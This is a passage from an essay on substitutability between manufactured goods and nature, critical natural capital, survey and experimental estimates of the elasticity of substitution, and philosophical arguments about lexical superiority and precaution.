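Technical progress changes this result. If better methods raised output by 1 per cent a year for given inputs, the same economy could keep its original 100 machines, replace the ones that broke, and still consume 8 units a year. Its oil use would fall by about 5 per cent a year, and 200 barrels would last for ever. Even at σ = ½, if each barrel went 1 per cent further every year, about 1,000 barrels could do the work of 10 barrels a year indefinitely. So a low σ doesn't by itself make an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource fail, but the economy does need a particular kind of progress to continue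 without end.

### Materials and tools

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who brought thermodynamics into economics, and Daly, his former student, replied that capital and resources are mainly complements. Workers and machines turn materials into products, so more machines don't remove the need for materials.

They were troubled by results like the one in the last row of the table, where after 4,950 years the economy makes as much as it did at the start with a ten-thousandth of the oil. That is possible if other fuels replace oil, but much harder to believe if R stands for all materials and energy. Ekins and colleagues cite an earlier warning that substitutions in an abstract production function "may well violate physical laws". A defender of the models can answer that output measures value, not weight, and that better designs create more value from the same materials, but value per kilogram would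 then have to rise without limit.

DesRoches (2019), in *Some Truths Don't Matter*, calls Daly's point the Aristotelian argument, because Aristotle distinguished the bronze of a statue from the sculptor and her tools. DesRoches objects that machines can make other machines out of manufactured materials. He says that even if those materials still contain natural energy, there is nothing to worry about, since energy cannot be destroyed. This misses Georgescu-Roegen's main concern, which is that usable energy runs out. Burning coal destroys no energy, but it disperses the energy as heat that can no longer drive an engine. DesRoches's better objection, which he takes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff, is that even if every statue needs some bronze, human ingenuity may overcome any reasonable shortage of it.

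DesRoches rejects two more of the usual arguments for strong sustainability. The first is that manufactured capital could not exist without natural capital, while nature could exist without machines. That is true, but a very small amount of nature might be enough to make all the machines people want. The second is that if machines and nature were perfect substitutes, nobody would have built machines. DesRoches replies that the same thing can be a substitute in one setting and a complement in another. Even if the two were perfect substitutes, people would still have a reason to build machines, because they often want more of something than nature provides. A household with a small well may buy bottled water even if it regards well water and bottled water as perfect substitutes.

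### Making things and wanting things

So far, σ has described the technology of production. A separate σ describes what people want, and the two can differ widely. A desalination plant may replace a river as a source of drinking water, but people who like to walk by the river still lose something. Conversely, someone might not care whether her electricity comes from coal or sunlight, even if running a steelworks without coal is very hard.

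Ekins and colleagues distinguish several functions of nature. It supplies raw materials and absorbs waste, both of which feed into production. It also provides amenities that people enjoy directly, such as the beauty of wild places. Finally, it supports life, for example by stabilizing the climate, and both production and enjoyment depend on this support.

The models of the 1970s concern the first of these functions. If machines replace oil easily, the economy can go on producing goods, but we still don't know whether people would accept those goods in exchange for a forest. That question can become more pressing as production grows, because when manufactured goods become more plentiful and the amount of nature stays the same, people will give up more and more goods for one more unit of nature, especially if σ in their preferences is low.

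### The parts of nature that people cannot do without

Strong sustainability requires only that some of nature be irreplaceable. Most of its defenders rely on the concept of critical natural capital, which Ekins and colleagues define as natural capital that performs important environmental functions and cannot be replaced in those functions by manufactured capital. The ozone layer, for example, absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. Hats and sunscreen can protect people's skin, but they do little to protect wheat fields or ocean plankton.

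DesRoches thinks definitions like this leave the word "irreplaceable" unexplained, so he offers a test. An ecological condition is basic for someone if removing it, with everything else held fixed, would soon end her existence. A minimum supply of oxygen, for example, is basic for humans. Which conditions are basic depends on the available technology. If chemists invented a synthetic liquid that did everything water does in the body, water would no longer be a basic condition, though it is one today.

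A full substitute would also have to leave the person at least as well off. DesRoches therefore separates functional substitutes, which do the same causal job, from welfare substitutes, which are as good from the person's point of view. Tube feeding isn't a full substitute for food if it keeps someone alive but makes her life worse. Nor is a drug that makes a starving person feel content without keeping her alive.

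The next problem is deciding how much of a critical stock people need to keep. Brand (2009), in *Critical natural capital revisited*, proposes that ecological resilience can help specify how critical a renewable part of nature is. Resilience is an ecosystem's ability to absorb disturbance without changing into a different kind of system. A shallow lake, for instance, may take in fertilizer from nearby farms for years and stay clear, then quickly turn murky. Cutting the fertilizer back to its earlier level may not make the lake clear again.

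Thresholds like this are a reason to keep a safety margin, because the harm done by the previous tonne of fertilizer is a poor guide to the harm the next one will do. But people needn't avoid fertilizer altogether, and if they knew exactly where the threshold was, they could safely go quite close to it.

Irreversibility is another reason for caution. People can rebuild a factory as long as somebody knows how, but they can't bring back most extinct species. Suppose a town can permanently drain a wetland now for a gain of 20, or wait a year and drain it for a gain of 18. By then the town will know whether the wetland is worthless or prevents floods and is worth 36, which are equally likely. Draining now is worth 20, more than the average of 18 from keeping the wetland for good. But if the town waits, it can drain a worthless wetland and keep a valuable one, which is worth 27 on average. Waiting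 would lose this advantage if the town could restore the wetland quickly and cheaply.

That calculation needs probabilities, which are often unknown. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Such ignorance is a reason to leave nature alone where possible, since people may be destroying something whose function they haven't discovered. But this reason is weak on its own, because economic sacrifices can have unforeseen consequences too. Neumayer (2025), in *Preserving natural capital in a world of risk, uncertainty, and ignorance*, counts biodiversity, the global climate and the ozone layer as critical, because they provide essential life support and people can destroy them irreversibly. He still wants decisions to take account of the cost of protection.

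Some ecological economists go further and give critical natural capital infinite value once it falls below a threshold. DesRoches explains why that doesn't work. Suppose doing nothing carries a 95 per cent chance of destroying the ozone layer, and intervening reduces it to 1 per cent. If the loss is infinitely bad, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so there is no reason to intervene. For the same reason, going slightly past a climate threshold would be exactly as bad as going far past it.

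DesRoches prefers to make the value infinite only relative to other goods. Then any chance of keeping the ozone layer is at least as good as a guaranteed ordinary gain, and a larger chance is still better than a smaller one. This solves the problem of indifference, but it also implies that people should give up any ordinary benefit for the tiniest reduction in the risk to the ozone layer. No society behaves like that. For example, when governments agreed to phase out CFCs, they made exemptions for asthma inhalers.

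### Would the two sides do anything differently?

DesRoches concludes that strong sustainability is probably true, because some basic ecological conditions almost certainly exist. He doubts that this matters for policy, because both sides would protect the same conditions. A policy that killed people by destroying one of these conditions would also reduce production and welfare, so no defender of weak sustainability would support it.

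The two sides would agree if they knew which conditions were basic, but they use different methods to find out. Ekins and colleagues point out that someone who starts by adding all capital into one monetary total can tell whether the total has fallen, but not whether it made sense to add the parts together. Someone who keeps separate accounts for nature can still combine them later if the evidence supports it.

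The total value of goods and nature, measured at fixed prices, can rise while welfare falls. Suppose people have 100 units each of goods and nature, and their welfare is the equal-weight CES function with σ = ½. At this point a unit of nature is worth one unit of goods, so an accountant values the total at 200. Later there are 250 units of goods and 50 of nature. At the old prices the total has risen to 300, but welfare has fallen from 100 to 83, and no further increase in goods could bring it back to 100. An accountant who kept updating the price of nature would have noticed the problem, since a unit of nature is now worth 25 units of goods. But the ozone layer, for example, isn't traded, so someone has to estimate its price, and the estimate depends on how well goods can substitute for nature, which is the question in dispute.

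This is a practical problem for official statistics. Under the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, past development counts as sustainable if total wealth has not declined in real terms. According to a UN issue paper, this implies a weak sustainability argument, though the accounts can also support stronger concepts of sustainability.

In *Resources, the environment, and economic growth* (2025), Neumayer argues that evidence cannot settle the general dispute, because it depends on unfalsifiable beliefs about future substitution and technical progress. The models above support this. At σ = ½, whether 1,000 barrels can last for ever depends on whether the output from each barrel will keep rising every year without end, and no observation made today could establish that. Claims about particular parts of nature are easier to test. Neumayer thinks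 the evidence supports the view that some parts are non-substitutable, and he recommends measuring each critical form of natural capital separately instead of using one overall measure.

Other recent assessments also stress the limits of substitution. François Cohen, Cameron Hepburn and Alexander Teytelboym reviewed the evidence on production in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (2019) and judged substitutability to be low to moderate. Dasgupta, who had helped to create the models of the 1970s, led a 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the UK Treasury. The Dasgupta Review found that manufactured capital per person doubled between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. It also argues that there is a limit to how efficiently people can turn nature's goods into products, so output cannot grow for ever. The review in effect rejects the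 endless technical progress that sustained the economy in the earlier example.

Godin and colleagues, writing for the French development agency, propose that planners assume by default that manufactured goods cannot replace natural resources, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a resource up. The proposal costs little if planners use it only to keep records, but it could be expensive as a rule for decisions, particularly for poor countries that need to turn some of their natural wealth into schools and hospitals.

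### A wood with a history

In *Life Beyond Capital*, the philosopher John O'Neill disputes the assumption behind the whole debate so far, that people value nature for what it does. He retells a joke in which Zsa Zsa Gabor says she can keep her husband young and healthy almost for ever by getting a new one every five years. The joke works because we expect her to care about a particular man, but she cares only that her husband is young and healthy, whoever he is.

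It is reasonable to value many things as replaceable. A carpenter who loses a hammer can use another one, and a household that wants warmth can get it from coal or wind. O'Neill stresses that sustainability depends on being able to switch energy sources in this way. But a friend cannot be replaced by someone else with equally good qualities, and he thinks the same is true of some places.

His example is Smithy Wood, an 800-year-old, twenty-acre wood near Sheffield that a proposed motorway service area threatened. The developers promised up to 600 acres of new and existing woodland in return. One ecological objection was that the new woodland would not contain the same mix of 121 plant species, which better planting might partly address. Yet even a perfect copy would lack the old wood's history and its place in local people's lives. If the objective counted acres and species, the exchange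 might register as an improvement.

A place or an animal can also be irreplaceable for a reason unrelated to attachment. O'Neill mentions Lonesome George, the last Pinta Island tortoise. A biologist who wanted the species to survive didn't have to care about any particular tortoise, but once only George was left, nothing could replace him.

O'Neill accepts that vital needs can sometimes justify destroying a place that people love. He objects to calling the result "no net loss" when those people have lost something that no gain elsewhere makes up for. This objection doesn't fit easily into the economists' framework. If a hospital is worth the loss of a wood, an economist will say that some exchange rate exists. O'Neill can reply that choosing the hospital shows only that it mattered more, and that the people who lost the wood may be no better off for it. But he doesn't provide a way to decide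 how large the vital need has to be, which anyone planning a hospital or a dam will have to do.

### Irreplaceable in total, tradable at the margin

Both sides can seem right about the ozone layer, depending on how much of it is lost. According to planetary estimates from 2009 that DesRoches reproduces, its thickness had fallen from 290 Dobson units before industry to 283, and the suggested safe limit was 276. People had used up half the margin and had gained refrigeration, among other things. Someone who considered only that exchange would call the ozone layer replaceable, but losing all of it would be a disaster that no quantity of refrigerators could offset.

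Other things people value may follow the same pattern. Most people will give up an evening with friends for extra pay, but few would accept a life without friends for any salary. Their willingness to make the first trade is very weak evidence that they would make the second.

Oxygen is irreplaceable because nothing else does its job in the body, so an invention that did the job equally well would make it replaceable. If people value friendship for its own sake, and not only for the comfort or company it provides, then no invention can replace it in that way. Technical progress can make people less dependent on particular means of staying alive, but it cannot provide substitutes for what they value for its own sake.

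## What do measured elasticities of substitution show?

Economists can observe only small trades, which are weak evidence about large ones. They have used these trades to estimate σ between nature and the things people buy. The estimates range from about 0.3 to 7, so they fall on both sides of 1, which separates essential goods from inessential ones.

Most of this research concerns ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean air, flood protection and places to walk. Many of these have no market price, so researchers often use contingent valuation. They describe a change, such as protecting a forest, and ask people how much they would pay for it.

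### From payments to σ

A single answer about willingness to pay reveals little about σ. Suppose someone has 100 units of goods and 100 units of nature, which matter equally to her, and is about to lose half the nature. She would pay up to 50 units of goods to prevent this, whatever σ is, because having 50 units of goods and 100 of nature is as good for her as having 100 of goods and 50 of nature. Asking how much she would accept as compensation for the loss would be more informative, since that amount rises as σ falls. But most estimates of σ come from surveys that ask about payments, which are limited by what a person has.

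Economists therefore look at how the payment changes with income. Let Y be her income, all of which she spends on goods, and let E be the amount of nature. Under the equal-weight CES function, the amount of goods she would give up for one more small unit of nature is

(Y/E)^(1/σ).

If her income doubles and nature stays the same, this payment rises by 41 per cent at σ = 2, doubles at σ = 1 and quadruples at σ = ½.

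The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage change in the payment that goes with a 1 per cent change in income. The economist Ebert pointed out in 2003 that this elasticity equals 1/σ, the exponent in the formula, so researchers can calculate σ by dividing 1 by the elasticity. If people with 1 per cent more income would pay 0.8 per cent more, σ is 1/0.8, or 1.25. At the dividing line, σ = 1, payments rise in proportion to income. If richer people would pay more, but a smaller share of their income, σ is above 1.

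### What the surveys found

Early results suggested that goods replace nature quite easily. Yu and Abler (2010) got a σ of 5 from payments for cleaner air in China. Jacobsen and Hanley's analysis of 46 biodiversity surveys across six continents found an income elasticity of 0.38, from which Baumgärtner and colleagues derived a σ of 2.63 in 2015. Given the uncertainty in that elasticity, σ could be between about 1.9 and 4.2.

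Drupp collected 18 estimates, with income elasticities from 0.14 to 1.16. These imply values of σ from 7.1 down to 0.86, and 16 of the 18 are above 1. Of the other two, one inferred the value of clean air in Italy from people's behaviour, and the other used votes on landscape protection in Switzerland. Neither asked people what they would pay. For air quality, the surveys in Drupp's collection that did ask imply a σ between 3 and 5, while the Italian study implies 0.86.

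The average of the 18 estimates implies a σ of 2.31. Drupp gave each study equal weight, so one American survey about recreation counted as much as Jacobsen and Hanley's 46 surveys together. He then assumed that people need 15 per cent of nature's present services for subsistence, which lowers today's σ to 2. If services kept declining by 0.52 per cent a year while goods grew by 1.88 per cent, σ would be 1.56 after 150 years, fall below 1 in year 255 and reach 0.66 after 300 years. It would fall below 1 in year 201 if people need 20 per cent of present services, and in year 333 if they need 10 per cent.

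The largest analysis so far is *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, by Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025). They started with 2,174 articles and kept 396 contingent valuation studies from 74 countries, which gave them 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay. After adjusting for differences between the surveys, they found an income elasticity of 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72), which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1.70 (1.38 to 2.22). Without most of the adjustments, the income elasticity was 0.38.

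The elasticity varies widely by region and income. It was 0.28 in Asia, 0.80 in Africa and 0.82 in Europe, which correspond to a σ of about 3.6, 1.25 and 1.2. It was 0.67 in the lowest-income quarter of the sample but 1.91 in the highest-income quarter, which puts σ there at about 0.5. That last estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent interval just includes 1.

The elasticity also differed by type of service, from 0.43 for water purification to 0.87 for spiritual and religious values. An average can mislead when σ differs between services. Suppose people would pay the same for a little more of either of two services, one with a σ of 2 and the other with a σ of ½. If goods become ten times as plentiful while both services stay constant, people will pay about 3 times as much for the first and 100 times as much for the second. Using the average σ of 1.25 would predict that they pay about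 6 times as much for each. As Drupp notes, quoting the economists Sterner and Persson, services that are hard to replace come to dominate the total.

Surveys in a single country gave a very different result. Heckenhahn and Drupp (2024), in *Relative Price Changes of Ecosystem Services*, collected 159 payment estimates from 36 German studies and found an income elasticity of 2.96, which implies a σ of 0.34. The standard error was 1.29, so one standard error either way gives a σ from 0.24 to 0.60. A 95 per cent interval for σ would run from about 0.2 to 2.3, so the data don't exclude a σ above 1.

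Part of the difficulty is that average incomes vary little within Germany. Incomes in the samples from western Germany averaged only about €2,500 a year more than in those from the east, and income alone explained 6 per cent of the variation in payments. The elasticity also depended on the type of payment, at 3.85 in surveys that asked for a single payment and 1.25 in those that asked for repeated ones, though neither figure is precise.

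### Watching people choose

*Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2024) estimates σ without using Ebert's relation. In an online experiment, 2,181 people in Germany each made 30 choices about how to divide a budget between money and donations to plant forest trees. The researchers topped up the donations by different amounts, so the price of trees relative to money was sometimes about three and sometimes about a third.

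Researchers infer σ from the pattern of choices. Someone who regards money and trees as perfect substitutes puts the whole budget into whichever is cheaper. Someone with a σ of 1 spends the same share of the budget on trees at every price, and someone with a σ of 0 always takes money and trees in the same proportion.

The median elasticity of substitution (σ) was about 0.4. The middle half of participants had values from about 0.08 to 0.84, and fewer than a quarter had values above 1. A fifth had a σ below 0.05, meaning they chose nearly fixed proportions.

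The researchers also checked whether people chose differently when the choice was real. For some participants, the researchers carried out one of the 30 decisions, picked at random, while for others every choice was hypothetical. They also varied whether the money went to the participant or to the German finance ministry. People gave less weight to trees when they could keep the money, but σ was similar in all versions. It did not vary systematically with income or how often people visited forests.

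These results come from 1,428 of the 2,181 participants. The researchers left out 394 people whose choices were too inconsistent and 249 who failed the comprehension check or finished unusually quickly or slowly. They also left out 110 who put nearly everything into one good, because such choices don't reveal σ. Many of these 110 might regard money and trees as good substitutes, but even if all of them did, fewer than a third of the enlarged group would have a σ above 1.

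A later version, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026), has about the same median. *Complementarity Preferences* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from the same month, reports that leaving out possible outliers among each person's decisions lowers the median σ slightly, to 0.34.

### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

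Heckenhahn and Drupp used payments and still got a σ below 1, so the split isn't simply between asking about payments and observing choices. Both low estimates come from Germany, and the global surveys also point to a low σ where incomes are highest. Perhaps people in rich countries, who already have plenty of goods, are less willing to accept more of them in place of nature. But the tree experiment found no such pattern between richer and poorer Germans.

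If σ does fall as people get richer, the CES function is wrong, because it keeps σ constant. Limited ability to pay doesn't explain the pattern, because basic needs would make the income elasticity fall as income rises, while the surveys suggest that it may rise. For example, if people need 2 units of goods before they can spend anything on nature, and σ is otherwise 2, the income elasticity would be 1 at an income of 4 units and about 0.56 at an income of 20.

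Payment surveys may also understate the effect of income. The economist Felix Schläpfer argues that respondents take cues from the survey about what a reasonable payment is. If rich and poor people take the same cue, their answers will be too similar, so the estimated income elasticity will be too low and the estimated σ too high. His comparison with voting studies supports an income elasticity of 1 or more. Drupp and colleagues reply that nobody has a clear test of this explanation, but accept that if it is correct, they overestimated σ.

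The tree experiment may instead underestimate σ. Its least consistent participants tended to have the lowest σ, and Drupp and colleagues think it plausible that random variation in people's choices lowers the estimates. The task is also adapted from one that economists use to study fairness, in which people divide money between themselves and somebody else. A participant who thinks it fair to give equal amounts to herself and to the trees will appear to have a σ near zero, even if she has no view about how well goods can replace forests.

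A more basic problem is that the sums were tiny compared with everything the participants owned and all the forests they could visit. Suppose someone has 1,000 units each of goods and nature, with a σ of ½, and can add 10 units to either. Her choice changes the ratio of goods to nature by 1 per cent, and the rate at which she would trade one for the other by about 2 per cent. If trees are 10 per cent cheaper than money, she should put the whole budget into trees, as though the two were perfect substitutes. Participants who insisted on a balance were therefore probably thinking about the amounts on the screen. The experiment measures how they wanted to divide those amounts, which may be quite different from how they would trade their possessions for the country's forests.

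Differences between people make the gap even harder to explain. Suppose one person has a σ of 2 and another a σ of ¼, and goods are twice as plentiful as nature. The first would pay 1.4 units of goods per extra unit of nature and the second would pay 16, an average of 8.7. If both had the average exponent (1/σ) of 2.25, each would pay only 4.8. People with a low σ therefore have a large influence on the average payments that the global analysis uses.

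In the tree experiment, the average of 1/σ is about 13, even after the researchers capped the highest tenth of the values. If these preferences applied to nature as a whole, and people had equal amounts of goods and nature and weighted them equally, then 1 per cent more income would raise the average payment by about 13 per cent. The estimate from the global surveys is 0.59 per cent. The two sets of results can't both describe the same CES preferences, so averaging them would not give a better estimate.

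The few participants with extreme preferences also make the economic value of nature hard to calculate. The researchers calculated in 2024 that differences between people raise average willingness to pay 17.5-fold, assuming goods are 10 per cent more plentiful than nature. In the 2026 slides, which leave out everyone with a σ below 0.02, the increase is 2.3-fold.

### What each estimate would mean for the music lover

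The table applies these figures to the earlier example, in which an assistant spends all of a fixed budget on music and none on food. It shows how much of the best possible utility would remain if food and music had each measured σ. This is only an illustration, since the studies concern nature, not food, and the example assumes equal weights.

| Estimate | σ | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Abler, air quality in China | 5 | 84% |
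| Baumgärtner and colleagues, biodiversity | 2.63 | 65% |
| Drupp, 18 studies, with a subsistence requirement | 2 | 50% |
| Drupp and colleagues, 396 studies worldwide | 1.70 | 37% |
| Drupp and colleagues, tree experiment | 0.4 | 0% |
| Heckenhahn and Drupp, 36 German studies | 0.34 | 0% |

The confidence interval of the worldwide estimate runs from 16 to 57 per cent. With the σ estimated for Asia, 76 per cent would survive, compared with 6 per cent using Africa's σ and 4 per cent using Europe's.

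The 50 per cent in Drupp's row would be right only if σ stayed at 2, which his subsistence requirement rules out.

Substitutability matters even under ordinary economic growth, where no optimizer abandons anything completely. Drupp and colleagues estimate that ecosystem services declined by about 1 per cent a year between 1993 and 2016, while output per person grew by 1.8 per cent. If people started with 100 units each of goods and nature and these rates continued for a century, they would have about 600 units of goods and 36 of nature. With equal weights, utility would rise from 100 to about 220 if σ is 1.70, but fall to 57 if σ is 0.4.

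The weights also matter. If nature had only a tenth of the weight, utility would rise to about 510 with the higher σ and 155 with the lower, so people would be better off on either estimate.

### Goods other than nature

Governments make similar assumptions about health and time. Drupp and colleagues note that official appraisals commonly let the values of health and travel time rise in line with income. The UK's environment department, for example, used to raise its estimate of the health damage from pollution by 2 per cent a year on this basis. By Ebert's relation, a value that rises in proportion to income implies a σ of 1, which would make health essential. But officials chose this rate of increase as a working rule, so it is not evidence that σ for health is 1.

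A second experiment in the 2026 slides compares goals with one another instead of with money. More than 6,500 people in 12 countries divided budgets between pairs of goals from the Ocean Health Index, a score of how well countries look after their seas. The ten goals include biodiversity, clean water, livelihoods, food and a sense of place. The official index is a plain average, which treats the goals as perfect substitutes.

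Drupp and colleagues report that using the participants' median preferences instead lowers the average country's score from 72 to 57. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lower substitutability, since changing the weights alone lowers the score by only about one point. The participants came from countries as different as Nigeria, Japan and Peru, so a reluctance to trade in such experiments is probably not unique to Germans. However, the experiment shares some of the tree study's weaknesses, since people who simply like balanced scores would also appear to have a low σ.

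### Far from present levels

The average payment in the global analysis was $164 a year, about 0.4 per cent of average income. Most of the surveys concerned small projects, and where a survey offered several sizes of improvement, the researchers used the smallest. They assumed that preferences about such projects also hold for the whole planet, though they acknowledged this might be wrong.

Ebert's relation can also fail without the data showing it. In the version where the music lover needs 2 units of food and her σ would be 2 if food were plentiful, her σ is 0.29 when she has 2.1 units of food and 7.9 of music. But if she gets 1 per cent more music, the amount of music she would give up for a little more food still rises by half a per cent, as it would if food were plentiful. An economist using Ebert's relation would therefore report a σ of 2, although the music lover is close to the point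 at which no amount of music could make up for losing more food.

The surveys compare people with different incomes, but an optimizer that neglected nature would change the amount of nature. Under the CES function, the payment depends only on the ratio Y/E, so halving nature raises it by as much as doubling income does. Real preferences may not be so symmetrical, and the direct evidence is mixed. According to Drupp and colleagues, some studies find that people would pay less for forests where there is already more forest, as the function predicts, while others find that they would pay more.

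Suppose, for instance, that people's true utility is

U = Y^0.41/0.41 − 1/E.

The payment for a little more nature is then Y^0.59/E². A survey of people with different incomes but the same amount of nature would find an income elasticity of 0.59, the same as the worldwide estimate. Ebert's relation would convert this to a σ of 1.70, implying that nature is inessential. Yet this utility falls without limit as nature approaches zero, whatever people's income.

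## Do people have values that nothing else can make up for?

Surveys of small payments cannot show what would make up for losing all one's friends or all one's freedom. Philosophers have studied this question by comparing imagined lives and societies, and psychologists have asked people which exchanges they would refuse. Some of these philosophers and many of the people surveyed hold that nothing could make up for certain losses.

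### Fifty good years

In *Well-Being* (1986), the philosopher James Griffin compared fifty years at a very high level of well-being with a much longer life at a very low one. The fifty years include satisfying relationships, appreciating great beauty and the chance to accomplish something. The longer life has none of these, and its simple pleasures only slightly outweigh its pain. Griffin found it plausible that the fifty good years are better than any number of poor ones. Derek Parfit likewise judged a "Century of Ecstasy" better than a "Drab Eternity" in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes.

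Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, trace this idea back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century. They call lexical superiority "weak superiority", which means that enough of one good is better than any amount of the other. In the stricter version, "strong superiority", any amount of the first good is better than any amount of the second. Most goods aren't related in either way. For example, someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would normally choose a long enough trip to Copenhagen over the week in Stockholm.

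Griffin's comparison persuades many people, but it doesn't isolate one value. The long life lacks friendship, beauty and accomplishment, so someone could agree with him and still think that more friendship could fully make up for a lack of beauty. People also struggle to imagine a million years of anything, and may be failing to add up so many small pleasures.

### Capabilities and liberties

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) separates the values that Griffin combines. She lists ten central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be, including bodily health, play, friendship and other relationships, and political control over one's surroundings. She argues that a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold level of each, and that more of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. For example, a government that denies some people a vote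 cannot compensate them by raising their incomes.

Nussbaum's *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) argues that when a poor country can't reach every threshold, its government should choose the best option available but should not regard the people who lose out as compensated. Her example is parents who can't send their children to school because they need the children's wages. The Indian state of Kerala arranged flexible school hours and gave the pupils a meal worth more than their lost wages. An official who thought the wages made up for the lost schooling would have had no reason to look for such a solution.

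She leaves each country to set its own thresholds. That is reasonable for a political theory, but it means we can't use the theory to work out how far an optimizer could reduce a capability before the loss became irreparable.

John Rawls gave a similar priority to basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a society may restrict one of these only for the sake of liberty, not for economic gain. He called this ordering lexical, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. But he wrote that "in general, a lexical order cannot be strictly correct", and offered his as an approximation for societies rich enough for people to make effective use of their liberties.

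One of Rawls's arguments was that as a society becomes richer, further economic gains matter less to people compared with liberty. This implies that richer people would give up more income for the same gain in liberty, but not an unlimited amount. In the equal-weight CES function with σ = ½, someone with a hundred times as much income as liberty would give up at most 10,000 units of income for one more small unit of liberty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that people might reasonably give up some political liberties for a time in return for great material gains, and Rawls's argument doesn't rule this out.

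Nussbaum and Rawls also describe what institutions owe people, which may differ from what makes a state of the world good. A government may owe every adult a vote even if some would be better off with the money spent on the election. So their theories are only indirect evidence about true utility.

### A chain of small steps

The best-known argument against superiority starts from the fact that small steps can connect very different goods. Suppose the quality of a year of life can range from 100 (superb) to 1 (barely worth living), and that fifty years at 100 are better than any number of years at 1.

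It seems that some number of years at level 99, perhaps a hundred, would be at least as good as fifty years at level 100. Similarly, perhaps two hundred years at level 98 would be at least as good as a hundred at level 99. If doubling the years always makes up for a one-point drop in quality, then about 3 × 10³¹ years at level 1 are at least as good as fifty years at level 100, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same contradiction follows however many extra years each step requires, as long as some number is enough.

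Anyone who keeps the starting assumption must therefore say that at one of the steps, no number of years at the lower level is enough. For example, some number of years at level 63 might be better than any number of years at level 62. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove more generally that if the first item in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, at least one item is weakly superior to the next. The proof assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, and that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An appendix to their earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, extends the distinction between the two kinds of superiority from objects to their attributes.

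One response is to conclude that no good is superior to another. The other is to accept that some good is superior to its neighbour, but deny that it must be much more valuable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show how this could work with three kinds of object, worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further object of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before, so the total value of each kind can never exceed 10, 6 and 4 respectively.

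| Value of one object | Value of two | Value of three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One object of the first kind is worth 5, which is better than any number of the third kind, because their total value never exceeds 4. But three objects of the second kind are better than one of the first, and three of the third are better than one of the second. The first kind is therefore strongly superior to the third, but no kind is strongly superior to the next one in the sequence. Each kind is still weakly superior to the next. For example, two objects of the first kind are worth 7.5, which no number of the second kind can reach.

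Weak superiority can be almost trivial in a model like this. Suppose one kind of object is worth 3.01 and another is worth 3. As the number of objects grows, their total value approaches 6.02 for the first kind and 6 for the second. Nine of the better objects are worth about 6.008, which is more than any number of the others. Yet an optimizer that replaced all the better objects with a huge supply of the others would destroy less than half a per cent of the value. So we can't infer that losing a good would be a catastrophe just because it is lexically superior to another. We would also need to know how much value the inferior good can provide.

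The drawback of this response is that an object's contribution must depend on what else there is. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if replacing any part of a whole with something at least as good always leaves the whole at least as good, weak superiority turns into strong superiority, and the sequence must contain an abrupt break. They find slight superiorities hard to believe in for pleasures that differ only a little in intensity, but easier to accept if well-being consists of several things, such as achievement and knowledge. Griffin's good life does consist of several things, so his view can survive the argument, but perhaps only as a claim that dull years have a limited total value.

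### Tiny chances of a great loss

Superiority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the principle that we should let any number of people have a mild headache rather than take one innocent life. If each headache is equally bad, however many there are, then a life must be infinitely more important than a headache. But infinite values make every risk of death equally bad, as we saw with the ozone layer.

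Smith avoids this by giving each outcome two scores, one for deaths and one for headaches. Smith compares options by expected deaths first, and uses headaches only to break an exact tie. A smaller risk of death is now better than a larger one. But suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody. The rule forbids the drive, and would even if a billion people had headaches. Since real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death, headaches would almost never matter.

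An obvious repair is to ignore risks below some level, say one in 50 million. Smith shows that this can make the right choice depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose someone is about to give a friend one pill from a pile of 100 million, ten of which are poisoned. If we count "the friend takes a poisoned pill" as one outcome, its probability is one in ten million, which is too high to ignore. If we count taking each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 100 million, so we ignore all ten. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, instead of those that are sufficiently improbable.

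DesRoches's proposal to treat the ozone layer as infinitely valuable only relative to other goods has the same structure as Smith's two scores. DesRoches and the philosopher Paul Bartha developed it into a formal version of the precautionary principle in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021). Their rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and to compare ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. They defend the rule partly on the practical ground that a simple rule may lead to better decisions when nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate expected utility. They don't claim that it describes true value exactly.

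The rule needs a line between catastrophes and ordinary harms, and Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that this line creates problems. Suppose a government deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. If its advisers agree that staying open would lead to at most 999, a large enough economic gain could justify it. But if an expert whom nobody much trusts then predicts 1,000, and there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain is enough, even though one extra patient can hardly matter that much. Stefánsson argues that making the line vague doesn't help, because the government could then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or find that every option is forbidden. He accepts that the problem may not arise for events such as human extinction, where there may be a difference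 in kind between a disaster and a near miss.

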